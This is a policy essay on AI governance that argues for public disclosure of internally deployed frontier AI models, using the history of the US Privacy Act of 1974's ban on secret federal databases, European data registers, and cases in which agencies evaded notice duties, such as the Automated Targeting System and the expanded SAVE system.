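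A deeper problem with confidential reports is that the public can't hold officials accountable for how they respond to them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's view that the government should be able to block the internal use of a model, through a process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports that power despite seeing huge problems with it. He thinks officials will inevitably have to make disputed calls, but he would still rather rely on them than on companies weighing their own risks. A company can at least complain if officials block its model, but if they allow a dangerous model that the public has never heard of, nobody outside the company and the government has any reason to question the decision.

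Disclosing that internal models exist would fill that gap while leaving the sensitive details with the regulator. Voters would know which models their officials were supposed to monitor, and reporters could ask whether the officials had done so. Amodei's outline for a law goes only part of the way. It would have companies assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents involving it. If companies had to publish nothing else, the public might first hear of an internal model after it had done damage.

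## Why did privacy law ban secret databases in the 1970s?

Congress banned secret federal databases in the Privacy Act of 1974 because agencies had been keeping files on citizens that neither legislators nor the public knew about, and asking the agencies to describe those files voluntarily had not worked. The Act requires agencies to publish a description of the databases they search by people's names or identifying numbers. It does not cover most private companies, and Congress did not create an independent agency to enforce it.

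### The Army's files on civilians

In the late 1960s the US Army spied on politically active civilians, saying it wanted to predict civil disturbances. Senator Sam Ervin, chair of the Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, described the programme in a summary reprinted in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974). Army agents went to churches, classrooms and public meetings, where they took notes, made recordings and photographed dissenters. They noted that one militant leader had lost his credit card, and in some cases they added a psychiatric diagnosis from medical records. The Army used at least four computers to sort these people by their beliefs, memberships or place of residence, and sent blacklists to other federal, state and local agencies.

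In 1970 the Army held several hundred thousand of these files, according to the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights' *Federal Data Banks and Constitutional Rights* (1974). The subcommittee knew about the computer system only because a magazine had exposed it. Former Army intelligence agents confirmed the story at hearings in 1971. A Defense Department official conceded that the decisions behind the programme had been "inappropriate", and the department eventually destroyed the files.

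Ervin's staff came across other databases by luck. Somebody sent them a memo in an unmarked envelope, in which the Secret Service asked for information on people who made embarrassing statements about officials. Scientists uncovered a blacklist at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) after wondering why prominent colleagues never got seats on its advisory boards.

### The Ervin survey

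Ervin decided that Congress needed an inventory of federal databases before it could legislate. Starting in January 1970, his staff sent questionnaires to 54 agencies, asking what each database contained, which law authorised it, who else could use it, and whether the agency told people they were in it. The staff did not have replies from all 54 until the spring of 1974.

The agencies reported 858 data banks. They gave record counts for 765 of these, which together held 1,245,699,494 records, or nearly six for every American at the time. The smallest contained ten records and the largest, from the census, 204 million. At least 29 appeared to be blacklists. The staff examined 544 of the responses more closely and found that only 16% cited a law expressly authorising the data bank, while 18% cited no statute. Where agencies answered the question about notice, they said they told people nothing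 in 42% of cases.

The true number of records was probably much higher, since an earlier Senate survey had found more than three billion in the mid-1960s. The two surveys may have used different counting methods, but the number of federal records is unlikely to have fallen by more than half while agencies were computerizing them.

Ervin wrote that getting answers from some agencies was like pulling teeth. The Commerce, Defense and Justice departments said that a data bank with someone's Social Security number, salary, race or history of drug addiction did not contain "personal" information. Some agencies left out all their paper files. The Department of the Interior only mentioned the payroll and personnel records it had to keep, and refused to describe anything else. Other departments answered the questions but classified the answers, and one classified the legal authority it relied on.

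The subcommittee was most disturbed by the General Services Administration, which manages property and purchasing for the rest of the government. In 1972 the agency reported two programmes that might be of interest, but did not mention FEDNET, a network it was planning that would have centralized data processing for an unlimited number of agencies. Officials had abandoned a similar plan, for a National Data Center, in the late 1960s after Congress and the public objected strongly.

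Ervin concluded that a voluntary survey could not identify all of the agencies' data banks and that the law had to require agencies to report them to Congress and the public. A count of unreleased AI models based on companies' own statements has the same problem, because it omits any models the companies chose not to mention.

### Five principles

While the survey was under way, HEW's secretary, Elliot Richardson, set up an advisory committee on computerized records. Its members included state legislators, computer specialists, a union official and private citizens, and most of them saw no urgent problem when they first met in 1972. They changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. In HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, published in July 1973, they warned that computers made it easy for an organisation's records to affect people's lives, while people had less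 and less influence over the records. They proposed a code of fair information practice based on five principles:

1. No organisation may keep a system of personal records "whose very existence is secret".
2. People must have a way to find out what is in their records and how the organisation uses them.
3. People must have a way to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
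4. People must have a way to correct or amend their records.
5. Organisations must make sure that their data are reliable enough for the intended use, and must take precautions against misuse.

The ban on secret systems comes first because the rights to see, limit and correct records are of little use without it. People who don't know that a file exists can't ask to see it, correct its errors or object to new uses of it. The fifth principle makes the organisation responsible for reliability, but outsiders can't check the reliability of a database they don't know about. The committee noticed that people hardly ever sued over record-keeping, and suggested that many never discovered that a record had caused their trouble. Ervin's staff found a few data banks whose subjects could review their entire files but had never heard that the files existed. They called the right of review in such cases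 "at best, ephemeral".

The HEW committee also considered making organisations notify everyone they held a file on, without being asked. It decided that this could be needlessly burdensome, for example for a company that already sends its customers monthly statements, and instead recommended that organisations tell anyone who asked whether they had a file. This made the public notice more important, because people would need it to find out where to ask.

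The committee based the principles on an idea it called "mutuality". A record usually exists because a person and an organisation have dealings with each other, so neither should decide alone what goes into it or how it is used. This reasoning doesn't apply well to an internal AI model, which need not hold a record about anyone. But the committee also wanted a public debate about whether a system should be set up at all, open to anyone with a view, including people who would never appear in its files. This second reason applies to AI models as much as to databases.

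### What the committee expected of organisations

The committee proposed that every organisation with an automated system of personal records publish a yearly notice of the system's "existence and character". An organisation with several systems would publish all its notices at the same time. Organisations would also have to give notice before starting or enlarging a system, early enough for people to comment. Federal agencies would use the Federal Register, the government's official daily journal, along with mailings and public hearings, and private organisations might advertise in newspapers.

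The notice would cover nine items, from the system's name to the procedure for contesting a record. Only the name and the fact that the system existed would count as existence disclosure in the sense used for AI models. The others would describe the system, including its purpose and who used the data. The principle forbids only secret existence, but its inventors never thought a list of names would be enough.

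The committee also tried to protect employees who exposed violations. Each organisation would have to set penalties for any employee who helped punish someone for taking evidence to the authorities, the press or the public. This protection is broader than that in California's SB 53, which does not protect AI company employees who go to journalists.

The committee expected the safeguards to require more "management attention and psychic energy" than money from most organisations. It regarded part of the cost as overdue spending on privacy, and part as insurance against a public backlash that could stop organisations from using computers at all. As evidence that the safeguards were feasible, it cited the Social Security Administration, which already let people see and correct their earnings records. The example was reasonable, but it was a single agency with a strong commitment to confidentiality,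 and the committee did not estimate the cost in dollars for anyone else.

Some people had proposed a federal agency that would register or license every automated system of personal data. The committee rejected the idea as complicated and costly, given the enormous number and variety of systems, and doubted that the public would support it. The committee preferred to have the courts enforce the rules. Violators would face civil and criminal penalties, and individuals could sue for damages, alone or as a group.

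### How the principle became law

Ervin and three other senators sponsored a bill, S. 3418, that put much of the committee's code into legal language. One of its stated purposes was to prevent federal employees from creating secret data banks on Americans. The Watergate hearings had recently revealed that officials were misusing personal files against political opponents, and almost all witnesses who spoke on the bill cited the hearings as a reason to act quickly.

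The original bill would have required agencies to notify everyone they kept a file on. Agencies objected to the cost, and the Senate Committee on Government Operations replaced this requirement with a public directory of federal information systems. The HEW proposal had also used a general announcement instead of individual letters.

The Senate passed its bill on 21 November 1974 and the House passed a different one on 11 December. With the session about to end, members settled the differences in informal talks instead of a formal conference. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* (Bushkin and Schaen, 1975) points out that Congress therefore never produced the usual official report explaining the compromise. Staff wrote an analysis instead, but the two chambers put different versions of it on record, and the differences may matter for interpreting the Act. President Gerald Ford, who had criticised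 FEDNET as vice-president, signed the Act on 31 December.

### The notice duty, step by step

An agency first has to decide whether it has a "system of records", which the Act defines as a group of records under the agency's control from which it retrieves information by a person's name or by an identifying number or symbol. A personnel database that staff search by employee name qualifies, but a cabinet of letters searched only by date does not, even if every letter names its author. This narrow definition and the Act's exemptions later let agencies avoid some of its requirements. The Act also protects only US citizens and permanent residents.

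If the agency does have such a system, it must publish a notice in the Federal Register. The Act's list of contents is close to the one that the HEW committee wanted:

| Subject | HEW committee's proposal, 1973 | Privacy Act, 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name of the system | Name and location |
| Purpose | Nature and purposes of the system | No separate item |
| People covered | Categories and number | Categories only |
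| Data | Categories, and which of them are on computer | Categories of records |
| Handling | Storage, retention and disposal | The same, plus how the agency retrieves records and controls access |
| Sources | Categories of sources | The same |
| Uses | All types of use and all classes of users | Each "routine use", with its purpose and the categories of users |
| Individual rights | How to find out about, see and contest a record | The same |
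| Responsible person | Name, title and address | Title and business address |

A "routine use" is a disclosure for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the information. Congress asked for less than the committee did on some points that would interest outsiders. For example, the notice describes the kinds of people in a database but not how many there are.

The Act originally required agencies to publish these notices at least once a year. Since a 1982 amendment, agencies have had to publish one when they set up or revise a system. Bushkin and Schaen trace this duty directly to the committee's first principle.

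At least 30 days before adding a new use of the information in a system, the agency must also announce the use in the Federal Register and invite written comments from the public. People can usually comment on new systems too, since a new system normally comes with a list of routine uses. The agency doesn't have to follow their advice. It must also give Congress and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's staff, advance notice of any proposal to create or alter a system, so that they can assess the effect on privacy.

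Finally, the Act makes it a misdemeanour for an official to wilfully maintain a system of records without publishing the required notice. The individual official, not the agency, can be fined up to $5,000.

The Senate Committee on Government Operations removed most of the criminal penalties from the original bill because it thought they would be hard to enforce and that the threat of prosecution might discourage employees from revealing wrongdoing. But it kept the penalty for secret data banks. This exception was sensible because someone who has never heard of a database has no reason to sue over it, unlike someone who has been refused access to a file.

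### What Congress left out

The HEW committee's proposals and the original Senate bill would both have covered private organisations. The American Civil Liberties Union supported this, and pointed out that the five largest companies in the retail credit industry held files on 54 million people. Business groups opposed it as too expensive, and argued that Congress had not held enough hearings on private databases. Alan Westin, a leading privacy scholar, wanted stronger privacy rights but warned of "the impracticality and dangers" of trying to register tens or hundreds of thousands of files of every kind.

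The Senate committee decided it lacked the time and evidence to write rules for the private sector, and called for a study instead. The Act covers a company that runs a system of records for a federal agency under contract, but not one that keeps files for its own purposes. It therefore offers no direct precedent for making a private AI company disclose what it uses internally. But Westin's objection is much weaker for frontier models because only a few companies build them.

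Congress also rejected an independent enforcement agency. The original bill would have created a board that could order violators to stop. The Senate Committee on Government Operations reduced this to a commission of five experts that could not issue binding rules but could demand documents, publish the directory and review plans for new databases. If the commission reported that a plan broke the rules, the agency proposing it would have had to wait 60 days before going ahead, giving Congress time to step in.

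The Ford administration opposed even this version, and the final Act created only a temporary commission to study privacy and make recommendations. Individuals could enforce some of their rights in court, and Congress told OMB to write guidelines for the agencies. The Senate committee had decided against putting its privacy experts in OMB, partly because they would then have been part of the president's staff.

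## What did the ban on secret databases achieve?

The ban gave Americans their first broad public inventory of federal databases on people, and it cost much less than officials had predicted. It did little to reduce the number of databases, and few ordinary citizens used the notices. Officials, journalists and advocates used them more, especially when another law gave them a way to act on what they learned.

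### The first inventory

Agencies had until 27 September 1975, about nine months after President Ford signed the Privacy Act, to publish their notices. By the end of that year, 85 agencies had announced 6,723 systems containing more than 3.8 billion records, according to Ford's first annual report on the Act, *Federal Personal Data Systems Subject to the Privacy Act of 1974* (1976). Belair noted in *Agency Implementation of the Privacy Act and the Freedom of Information Act* (1977) that the first set of notices filled more than 3,000 pages of small print in the Federal Register.

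Senator Ervin's survey had taken four years to find 858 data banks with about 1.2 billion records. Once the law required agencies to announce their systems, they listed nearly eight times as many in less than a year. Part of the difference is that 4,882 of the announced systems were paper files, which some agencies had left out of their replies to Ervin. But the other 1,841 systems were at least partly computerized, and they alone were more than twice his total.

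Both totals depend on how agencies grouped their files. GAO, Congress's audit office, compared three agencies' accounting records in *Department of Housing and Urban Development's Privacy Act Systems of Records* (GAO, 1980). The housing department listed one system with 29 categories of records, while the other two spread the same categories over several systems.

About two-thirds of the systems were for routine internal administration, such as personnel files and parking permits, and held only a fifth of the records. Nine systems, belonging to the Census Bureau, the Social Security Administration and the Treasury, held more than half of the records that agencies kept for their public programmes. A reader had to get past thousands of trivial notices to find the few about systems that affected most of the population.

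Agencies could exempt intelligence and law-enforcement files from many of the Act's rules, but they still had to publish a notice that each system existed. They claimed at least one exemption for 889 systems. Even the Central Intelligence Agency announced 57 systems. Congress evidently thought the public could know that a sensitive database existed without seeing its contents.

Some agencies cleared out files while preparing their lists. Seventeen told the White House they had eliminated systems, and another eighteen had kept all their systems but reduced the information in them. The Defense Department discarded about 15% of the forms it used to collect personal information, according to *The Privacy Act of 1974*, an assessment by the Privacy Protection Study Commission, a temporary body Congress had set up.

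The government-wide total hardly changed, though. Agencies reported 6,753 systems at the end of 1976, 30 more than a year earlier, although more agencies were reporting by then. Many agencies had rushed to meet the deadline and simply listed what they had, promising to review it later. Belair interviewed about 35 people, including officials at ten agencies, and saw little sign that agencies had voluntarily changed what they collected. The true effect may have been somewhat larger, because most agencies had kept no count of the records they destroyed before the Act took effect.

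### The 1977 assessment

The Commission published its main findings in July 1977. Its staff had held hundreds of interviews with federal employees, read the agencies' annual reports and taken testimony at hearings. Its vice-chairman, Willis Ware, had earlier chaired the HEW committee that proposed the ban on secret systems, so the Commission had no obvious reason to judge the ban harshly.

*Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (Privacy Protection Study Commission, 1977) called the Privacy Act of 1974 "a large step forward" but concluded that the public had benefited less than expected. It called agencies' compliance "neither deplorable nor exemplary" and found that the Act barely dealt with some of the most important questions about personal records.

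The Commission thought the notices were meant to let "interested and knowledgeable parties" examine what agencies were doing, and to make citizens aware of the systems likely to contain their records. It saw progress on both aims, but more on the first. It complained that many notices were too general, and that agencies did not have to describe how their own staff used the information, even though it thought these internal uses were often the more significant ones. The public reports that American AI laws require have a similar gap, since internal use doesn't trigger them.

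The Commission's most important criticism was that nobody had the job of deciding whether an agency should have a given database. The HEW committee had wanted a public debate about that question, but under the Act an agency could go ahead once it had announced its plan.

The Act cost much less than predicted. In 1974, OMB estimated that the whole Act would cost $200–300 million a year, plus $100 million to start up. It later put the actual costs at $36.6 million for the first year of operation and $29.5 million for startup. About a quarter of the operating cost went to logging each disclosure of a record to someone outside the agency, which is a separate task from announcing that a system exists.

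Congress did not take up the Commission's proposal to rewrite the Act. In *National Privacy Policy Message to the Congress*, Carter (1979) wrote that the Act was "working reasonably well" and was too new for major revisions. He ordered some administrative changes instead, including earlier scrutiny of planned systems and an office in every agency to handle privacy issues.

### The 2003 assessment

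GAO surveyed 25 agencies for *Privacy Act* (GAO, 2003). These agencies had about 2,400 systems of records, around 70% of which contained electronic records, according to Government Executive's *OMB challenges report on Privacy Act compliance* (2003). In 1975, only 27% of all federal systems used computers.

GAO found that compliance was generally high but varied with the requirement. It estimated that agencies always issued the required rule explaining why a system was exempt from parts of the Act. But in 29% of cases they lacked adequate safeguards to ensure that information was accurate, relevant and up to date before they gave it to someone outside the federal government, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*. Only 17 of the 25 agencies had written policies for deciding whether they needed all the information they collected.

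This pattern makes sense because publishing a notice is easier than keeping millions of records accurate, and easier for an outsider to check. A 1978 GAO audit, *Agencies' Implementation of and Compliance With the Privacy Act Can Be Improved*, found only three systems without a published notice. But auditors may miss unannounced systems, and the agencies reported the 2003 figures themselves.

According to Nextgov's *Privacy report draws OMB's ire* (2003), GAO concluded that the government "cannot adequately assure the public" that it was protecting all their legal privacy rights. GAO partly blamed OMB for giving agencies too little guidance, and OMB disputed the report. Uneven compliance is not surprising, since the HEW committee had expected individuals to enforce the rules in court and Congress had left oversight to an office with many other duties.

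### The Automated Targeting System

On 2 November 2006, the Department of Homeland Security published a notice in the Federal Register about a computer system that assessed the risk posed by people crossing the US border. *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2006) said that the department was not collecting anything new and was only providing "additional notice and transparency". The notice would take effect on 4 December unless public comments persuaded the department otherwise.

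The Washington Post reported on the notice the next day under the headline "US Plans to Screen All Who Enter, Leave Country", which is listed on the ACLU's *Automated Targeting System* page. Advocacy groups also read the notice as a plan. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wrote in *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* that the department had revealed a system that "will assign" risk assessments to tens of millions of citizens. The ACLU's *Comments of the American Civil Liberties Union* referred to the department's "intention to institute a program".

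In fact the programme had been running for about four years, the Associated Press reported on 30 November in a story that HeraldNet ran as *Air travelers being rated for safety risks*. Federal agents had used computers to score millions of travellers, including Americans, on the risk that they were terrorists or criminals. The scores depended on things like how travellers had paid for their tickets, where they liked to sit and what meal they had ordered. The government planned to keep the scores for 40 years, and travellers could not see them or challenge them directly.

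Specialists who read the notice closely had therefore missed that the system was already in use. The ACLU described it as a cargo-screening programme that the department had apparently extended to people, so someone could have known the system's name for years and still thought it was for inspecting containers. An entry for an AI model could similarly mislead readers if it named the model without stating that staff were already using it.

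Some of the objections were legal. The ACLU argued that the scoring violated a ban imposed by Congress, and that neither Congress nor the public had been properly notified. The Identity Project, which campaigns for the right to travel anonymously, also called the system illegal in comments filed on 4 December. Its *Chertoff thinks it's "righteous" to give each traveler a terror score* (2006) reports that the Homeland Security secretary, Michael Chertoff, replied four days later that the law required the programme and that he thought it was "righteous". On the same day as his reply, the department published a second notice (Department of Homeland Security, 2006) extending the comment period to 29 December. According to the ACLU, this notice also confirmed that the scoring was already under way.

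The department eventually received 641 comments, according to its *Discussion of Public Comments Received on the Automated Targeting System*. In August 2007 it replied to them and issued a revised notice, a proposed rule and an assessment of the system's effects on privacy, all listed on the Electronic Privacy Information Center's page *Automated Targeting System*. The revised notice cut the period for keeping records from 40 years to 15 and let travellers ask for their airline booking data, but not their risk assessments.

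The notice led to some real improvements, but the department kept the programme. In 2017 EPIC was still in court seeking documents about a related programme that scored travellers using data from the Automated Targeting System. EPIC's lawyer complained that people did not know how the government generated the scores or what factors it considered.

### Who reads the notices?

The public response in 2006 was unusual. Of the 85 agencies that published notices in 1975, 41 received no comments from the public on their notices or rules, and none received more than three. Many received comments only from a task force that OMB had set up to review their rules.

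The Commission observed that few Americans had ever heard of the Federal Register. The government also published the notices in a five-volume set, which the Commission found very hard to use because the order had no apparent logic. Most of the people who asked to see their records were federal employees, who had learned about the Act at work. The Commission thought the best way to reach other citizens was to put a short statement on the forms they filled in. But the first year's reports showed no measurable change in people's willingness to provide information, so even those who read the statements may not have acted on them.

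Journalists and advocates are better readers of these notices because their job is to find the interesting one among thousands and explain it to everyone else. They also know which laws a system might break. In 2006 they turned an obscure notice into a national story within a month, although the Associated Press had to discover how long the scoring had been going on.

The courts played little part in enforcing the duty to publish notices. The Commission pointed out that anyone suing an agency for damages had to show both actual injury and wilful or intentional misconduct, and that showing injury from a missing notice would probably be impossible. It recommended letting people sue to make an agency comply without having to prove harm. The criminal penalty also did not apply to an official who had merely overlooked the duty to publish.

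Officials may have benefited the most. The Postal Service told the Commission that the Act had helped it "get a handle" on record-keeping in thousands of field offices for the first time. Agencies also sent Congress and OMB advance reports that were more detailed than the public notices, and some people credited these reports with discouraging questionable projects. The FBI apparently abandoned a planned database of known or alleged terrorists, and the Navy scaled down a large study of the attitudes of personnel it was sending overseas. Both examples are second-hand, and the agencies may have had other reasons for changing their plans.

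But there were far too few people to read the advance reports. In 1976 agencies submitted 75 of them, covering 808 systems, and the responsible Senate and House committees each assigned only one staff member to review them. Agencies also asked OMB to waive the 60-day waiting period for 467 systems, and it agreed for 439. The shortage of staff supports the worry that state offices receiving AI companies' confidential summaries will not have enough people to examine them properly.

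### Europe's registers

European governments began with stricter rules and applied them to private companies as well. Sweden's Data Act of 1973 required organisations to get a permit from a new Data Inspection Board before they started most computerized files on people. The board could attach conditions or refuse, so it could decide whether a file should exist, which no American body was responsible for deciding. But officials had far too many ordinary files to judge each one, and from 1982 Sweden required individual permits only for more sensitive files.

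Britain's Data Protection Act of 1984 required organisations that held personal data on computers to register with a Data Protection Registrar. The public could look up why each organisation held data, what types it held, where the data came from and who was likely to receive it. Holding such data without registering was a crime. However, the registrar could enforce the Act's principles of good practice only against registered organisations, so those that failed to register also escaped the principles unless someone prosecuted them. Britain's next data protection law, in 1998, corrected this by applying the principles whether or not an organisation had registered.

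The European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive generally required organisations to notify a national authority before they began automated processing of personal data. The authority kept a register that anyone could inspect. The register left out descriptions of security measures, much as Charnock and colleagues would keep the details of AI monitors and filters confidential. Countries could exempt low-risk processing and organisations that appointed an independent data protection official.

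The EU abolished the general duty to notify with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Recital 89 says that notification created administrative and financial burdens but "did not in all cases contribute to improving the protection of personal data". It calls for procedures that focus on high-risk processing instead.

| Subject | 1995 Directive | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
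| Inventory of processing | Organisations notify the authority, which keeps a public register | Organisations keep their own records, which the authority can demand but the public can't |
| Risky processing | The authority or a data protection official examines it before it starts | The organisation assesses the risks, and consults the authority if a high risk would remain |
| People in the data | The organisation informs them and lets them see their data | The same, with more detail |
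| Security breaches | No general duty to report | The organisation reports most breaches to the authority within 72 hours, and informs the people affected if the risk to them is high |

Britain still has a public register, but it now lists the organisations that pay a data protection fee and no longer describes what they do with the data. New York's list of frontier AI developers will similarly name the companies but not their models.

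The Directive's general duty could apply to almost any organisation with a computer, including small shops and clubs. The complaint about burden, like Westin's in the 1970s, is therefore much weaker for frontier AI. The complaint about usefulness is harder to dismiss. A register full of standard phrases protects nobody, and a list of model names could become just as uninformative. But the recital states the legislators' judgment without giving any measurements, and the words "in all cases" suggest they thought notification had sometimes helped.

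The GDPR could drop the public register partly because it requires organisations to inform the people whose data they hold. With an internally deployed model, there is no obvious group to inform. If an AI company only had to keep private records and assess its own risks, as organisations do under the GDPR, the public might never learn that the model existed.

### What a notice can do without other rights

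The Privacy Act doesn't isolate the effect of disclosing that a system exists, because every notice contained more than a name, and most came with rights to see and correct records. The systems that agencies exempted from those rights come closest to a test. People could read that such a system existed, but the Act gave them no way to find out what it contained about them.

Those people could often use the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 instead, which let anyone request a federal record. If an agency refused and the requester sued, the agency had to justify its refusal in court. The Commission found that people continued to rely on this older law to see their own files, partly because it set time limits for a reply. A notice helped them by telling them what to ask for, but they needed the older law to make the agency answer.

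Freedom-of-information laws generally don't apply to private companies. If an AI company had to disclose only that an internal model existed, it could decline to tell a reporter what the model was for. Employees, customers or investors might still pressure the company, and a legislature could demand more. The Department of Homeland Security shortened its retention period after hundreds of people objected, but it had invited their comments and had to consider them. An AI company wouldn't have to consider objections unless a law required it.

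## How was the ban on secret databases evaded?

To evade the ban, federal agencies arranged their data so that the Privacy Act did not apply, or announced a database but described it loosely, inaccurately or too late. They seldom hid a whole database. Several of the more common methods were lawful. Courts and auditors found breaches in others, but the officials responsible had little to fear from the Act's penalties.

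### Records that staff do not look up by name

The Privacy Act requires an agency to publish a notice only for records that its staff look up by a person's name or identifying number, no matter how much other records reveal about people. *The Privacy Act of 1974: An Overview* (1976), a note in the Duke Law Journal, pointed out that the Act does not apply to a database that an agency could easily search by name until the agency starts doing so.

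The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, applied this definition strictly in the 1996 case *Henke v. Department of Commerce*. A man who had applied for a government technology grant wanted to see what reviewers had written about his proposals. Staff could have searched the department's grant database by name, but the court held that this ability was not enough because they did not retrieve records that way in practice. The database was therefore not a system of records that the department had to open to him or, by the same definition, announce to the public.

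This route is lawful. The Duke note argued that it would cause few problems, because most records filed under something other than a name would never affect a decision about an individual, and people could request some of them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Privacy Act also restricts records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, such as attending a protest. These were good reasons in 1976, when clerks had to know where a person's paper file was to find it, but they are weaker now that staff can find a name almost anywhere in a database with an ordinary text search. After *Henke*, whether an agency must disclose a database depends on how often staff search it by name, which outsiders can hardly check.

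### Exemptions for police and intelligence files

The Central Intelligence Agency, and any agency or unit that mainly enforces criminal law, can exempt a system from most of the Act. It can then refuse to tell people whether they are in the system, to let them see or correct their records, or to name its sources. It can also exempt the system from the requirement to keep records accurate. Other agencies can claim a narrower exemption for certain material, such as classified information, investigation files and records that the Secret Service uses to protect the president. An agency must publish a rule explaining why it needs an exemption.

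An exempt system still needs a notice, though a shorter one. Even the CIA must publish the system's name and location, the kinds of people and records in it, its routine uses, how the agency stores and controls the records, and which official is responsible.

The Justice Department used the broader exemption in March 2003 for the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database that police across the country check for wanted people and criminal histories. The exemption released the FBI from the duty to keep those records accurate, relevant, timely and complete. The department said investigators cannot know in advance which information will prove accurate. That reasoning holds for a tip in an open investigation but is less convincing for an arrest warrant that a court has cancelled. The exemption was lawful, and the database's existence was public, but people with errors in their records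 lost one of the Act's main protections against them.

### Broad notices and elastic "routine uses"

The Privacy Act generally forbids an agency to disclose a person's record without written consent, even to another agency. The most flexible exception is for "routine uses", which each agency lists for itself. To rely on it, the agency must have described the use in a published notice, and the purpose of the disclosure must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record.

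Agencies can pass the first test by writing a description that covers almost anything. In 1987 OMB made the second test easier to pass too, by advising that a routine use could include whatever was "necessary and proper". Courts have been stricter. In *Britt v. Naval Investigative Service* (1989), navy investigators had given their file on a Marine reservist to his civilian employer, the Immigration and Naturalization Service, and defended the disclosure by citing a broadly worded routine use. The appeals court rejected this defence because it required a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the reasons for collecting and disclosing a record, and the navy had collected this one for a criminal investigation, not to help an employer judge its staff.

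A broad notice is therefore usually lawful in itself, but an agency may break the law when it relies on one for a particular disclosure. People can challenge a disclosure only if they find out about it, and they can't tell from a notice that allows sharing with dozens of kinds of recipient which ones actually receive records. The Privacy Protection Study Commission complained about overly general notices in 1977, but agencies have had little reason to be more specific, since a narrow description may force them to publish another notice later.

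### Five years of face recognition without an adequate notice

The FBI's face recognition system lets law-enforcement agencies search more than 30 million photographs, according to GAO's *Face Recognition Technology* (2016). The system had been in place since 2011. HSToday reports that the Justice Department published no notice addressing face recognition until 5 May 2016, after GAO had finished its review.

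The department was also late with its privacy impact assessments, separate documents in which agencies examine the risks of a new technology. An FBI unit called FACE Services was running searches for agents before the department published an assessment of its work. The FBI also made significant changes to the main system without promptly updating that system's assessment.

The Justice Department replied that its existing notices covered the unit's work, according to Nextgov's *GAO wants more privacy protections for facial recognition data* (2016). A GAO lawyer told a federal advisory board that FBI officials had thought face recognition "was the same as looking through mug shots". If they believed that, they would have seen no new use to announce. But a computer can search millions of faces, while a detective with an album can check only a few hundred, and GAO concluded that the law required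 a notice for the computer searches. An AI company that retrains a model will face a similar temptation to describe the result as the old model.

GAO found that the department had failed to meet a legal requirement, but the department did not concede this. GAO made six recommendations, including that the department find out why its assessments had been late. Ten months later, the department and the FBI still disagreed with three of them, according to GAO (2017). In June 2019, Goodwin, a GAO director, testified to a House committee that the department and the FBI had taken some action but that more work remained (*Face Recognition Technology*, 2019).

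### The expansion of SAVE

Congress created the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements system (SAVE) in 1986 so that agencies could check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for public benefits. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs it. Until 2025, officials generally looked up one person at a time, using a DHS-issued number, and the system had no information about most people born in the United States.

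In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to help states check the citizenship of registered voters. On 22 May DHS launched a much larger version of SAVE. It was connected to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states check many people at once. A state uploads a spreadsheet of names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS passes these to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether each person matches its records and whether it lists them as a citizen, as foreign-born or as dead. If the state supplies only the last four digits of a number, DHS receives the full number for its own records.

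DHS had published at least eight notices about SAVE and its predecessor since 2001, so it knew the procedure. This time it published nothing in the Federal Register before the launch. Its own privacy analyses from July and September 2025 described the change as "not in compliance" with the Act, according to federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan's ruling in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued in September. DHS published a notice on 31 October, more than five months after the launch, and the Social Security Administration published its own on 12 November.

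The DHS notice invited comments until 1 December but put the modified system into effect immediately. The new routine uses were to start on 1 December regardless of the comments. One of them allowed DHS to share records with federal, state and local governments "and other authorized entities" to help determine someone's citizenship. Press releases had already told the public about the expansion, but people had no official account of the data involved and no chance to object beforehand.

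The delay mattered because the Social Security data were not reliable for checking citizenship. People who become citizens don't have to tell the Social Security Administration, so its records may still list them as foreigners. A member of one plaintiff group had tried to correct such an entry and failed. In Texas, officials made some citizens prove their citizenship and cancelled the registrations of others. Earlier notice would have given people time to warn about the problem, though it would not have fixed the records.

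### The lawsuits over SAVE

In November 2025, Sooknanan refused to block the system because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. On 22 June 2026, after states had begun using it, she ruled that it violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. She set aside the modified system and both notices.

Judge Sooknanan found that the agencies had violated the Privacy Act in two ways. They had started using records in a new way without giving the public 30 days' notice and a chance to comment. They had also disclosed records for a purpose incompatible with the original one, since the Social Security Administration had collected the data to administer benefits and establish whether people could work, not to check voter rolls. The government argued that Social Security numbers were not "collected" because the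 agency issues them. The judge answered that the agency collects a record when it attaches a number to the name and other details a person provides. This seems right, because otherwise an agency could escape the rule by giving everyone in a database a number.

The government asked to keep using the system during its appeal, but a panel of the D.C. Circuit refused on 4 September by two votes to one. The panel decided only that the government had not made a strong enough case for pausing the ruling (*League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, 2026). It relied on the Social Security Act, which it considered sufficient to support the judgment without the Privacy Act. EPIC, a plaintiff, overstates the result in *Appeals court rejects Trump administration effort to reinstate SAVE voter purge database* (2026), which says the appeals court upheld the ruling.

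The Supreme Court granted the pause on 25 September, with three justices dissenting. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that the ruling hindered federal help with the midterm elections. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to citizens who might lose their voter registration. The order in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) lets the government keep using the modified system until the appeal ends, and longer if the Court takes the case. By late November the Court had recorded no further action.

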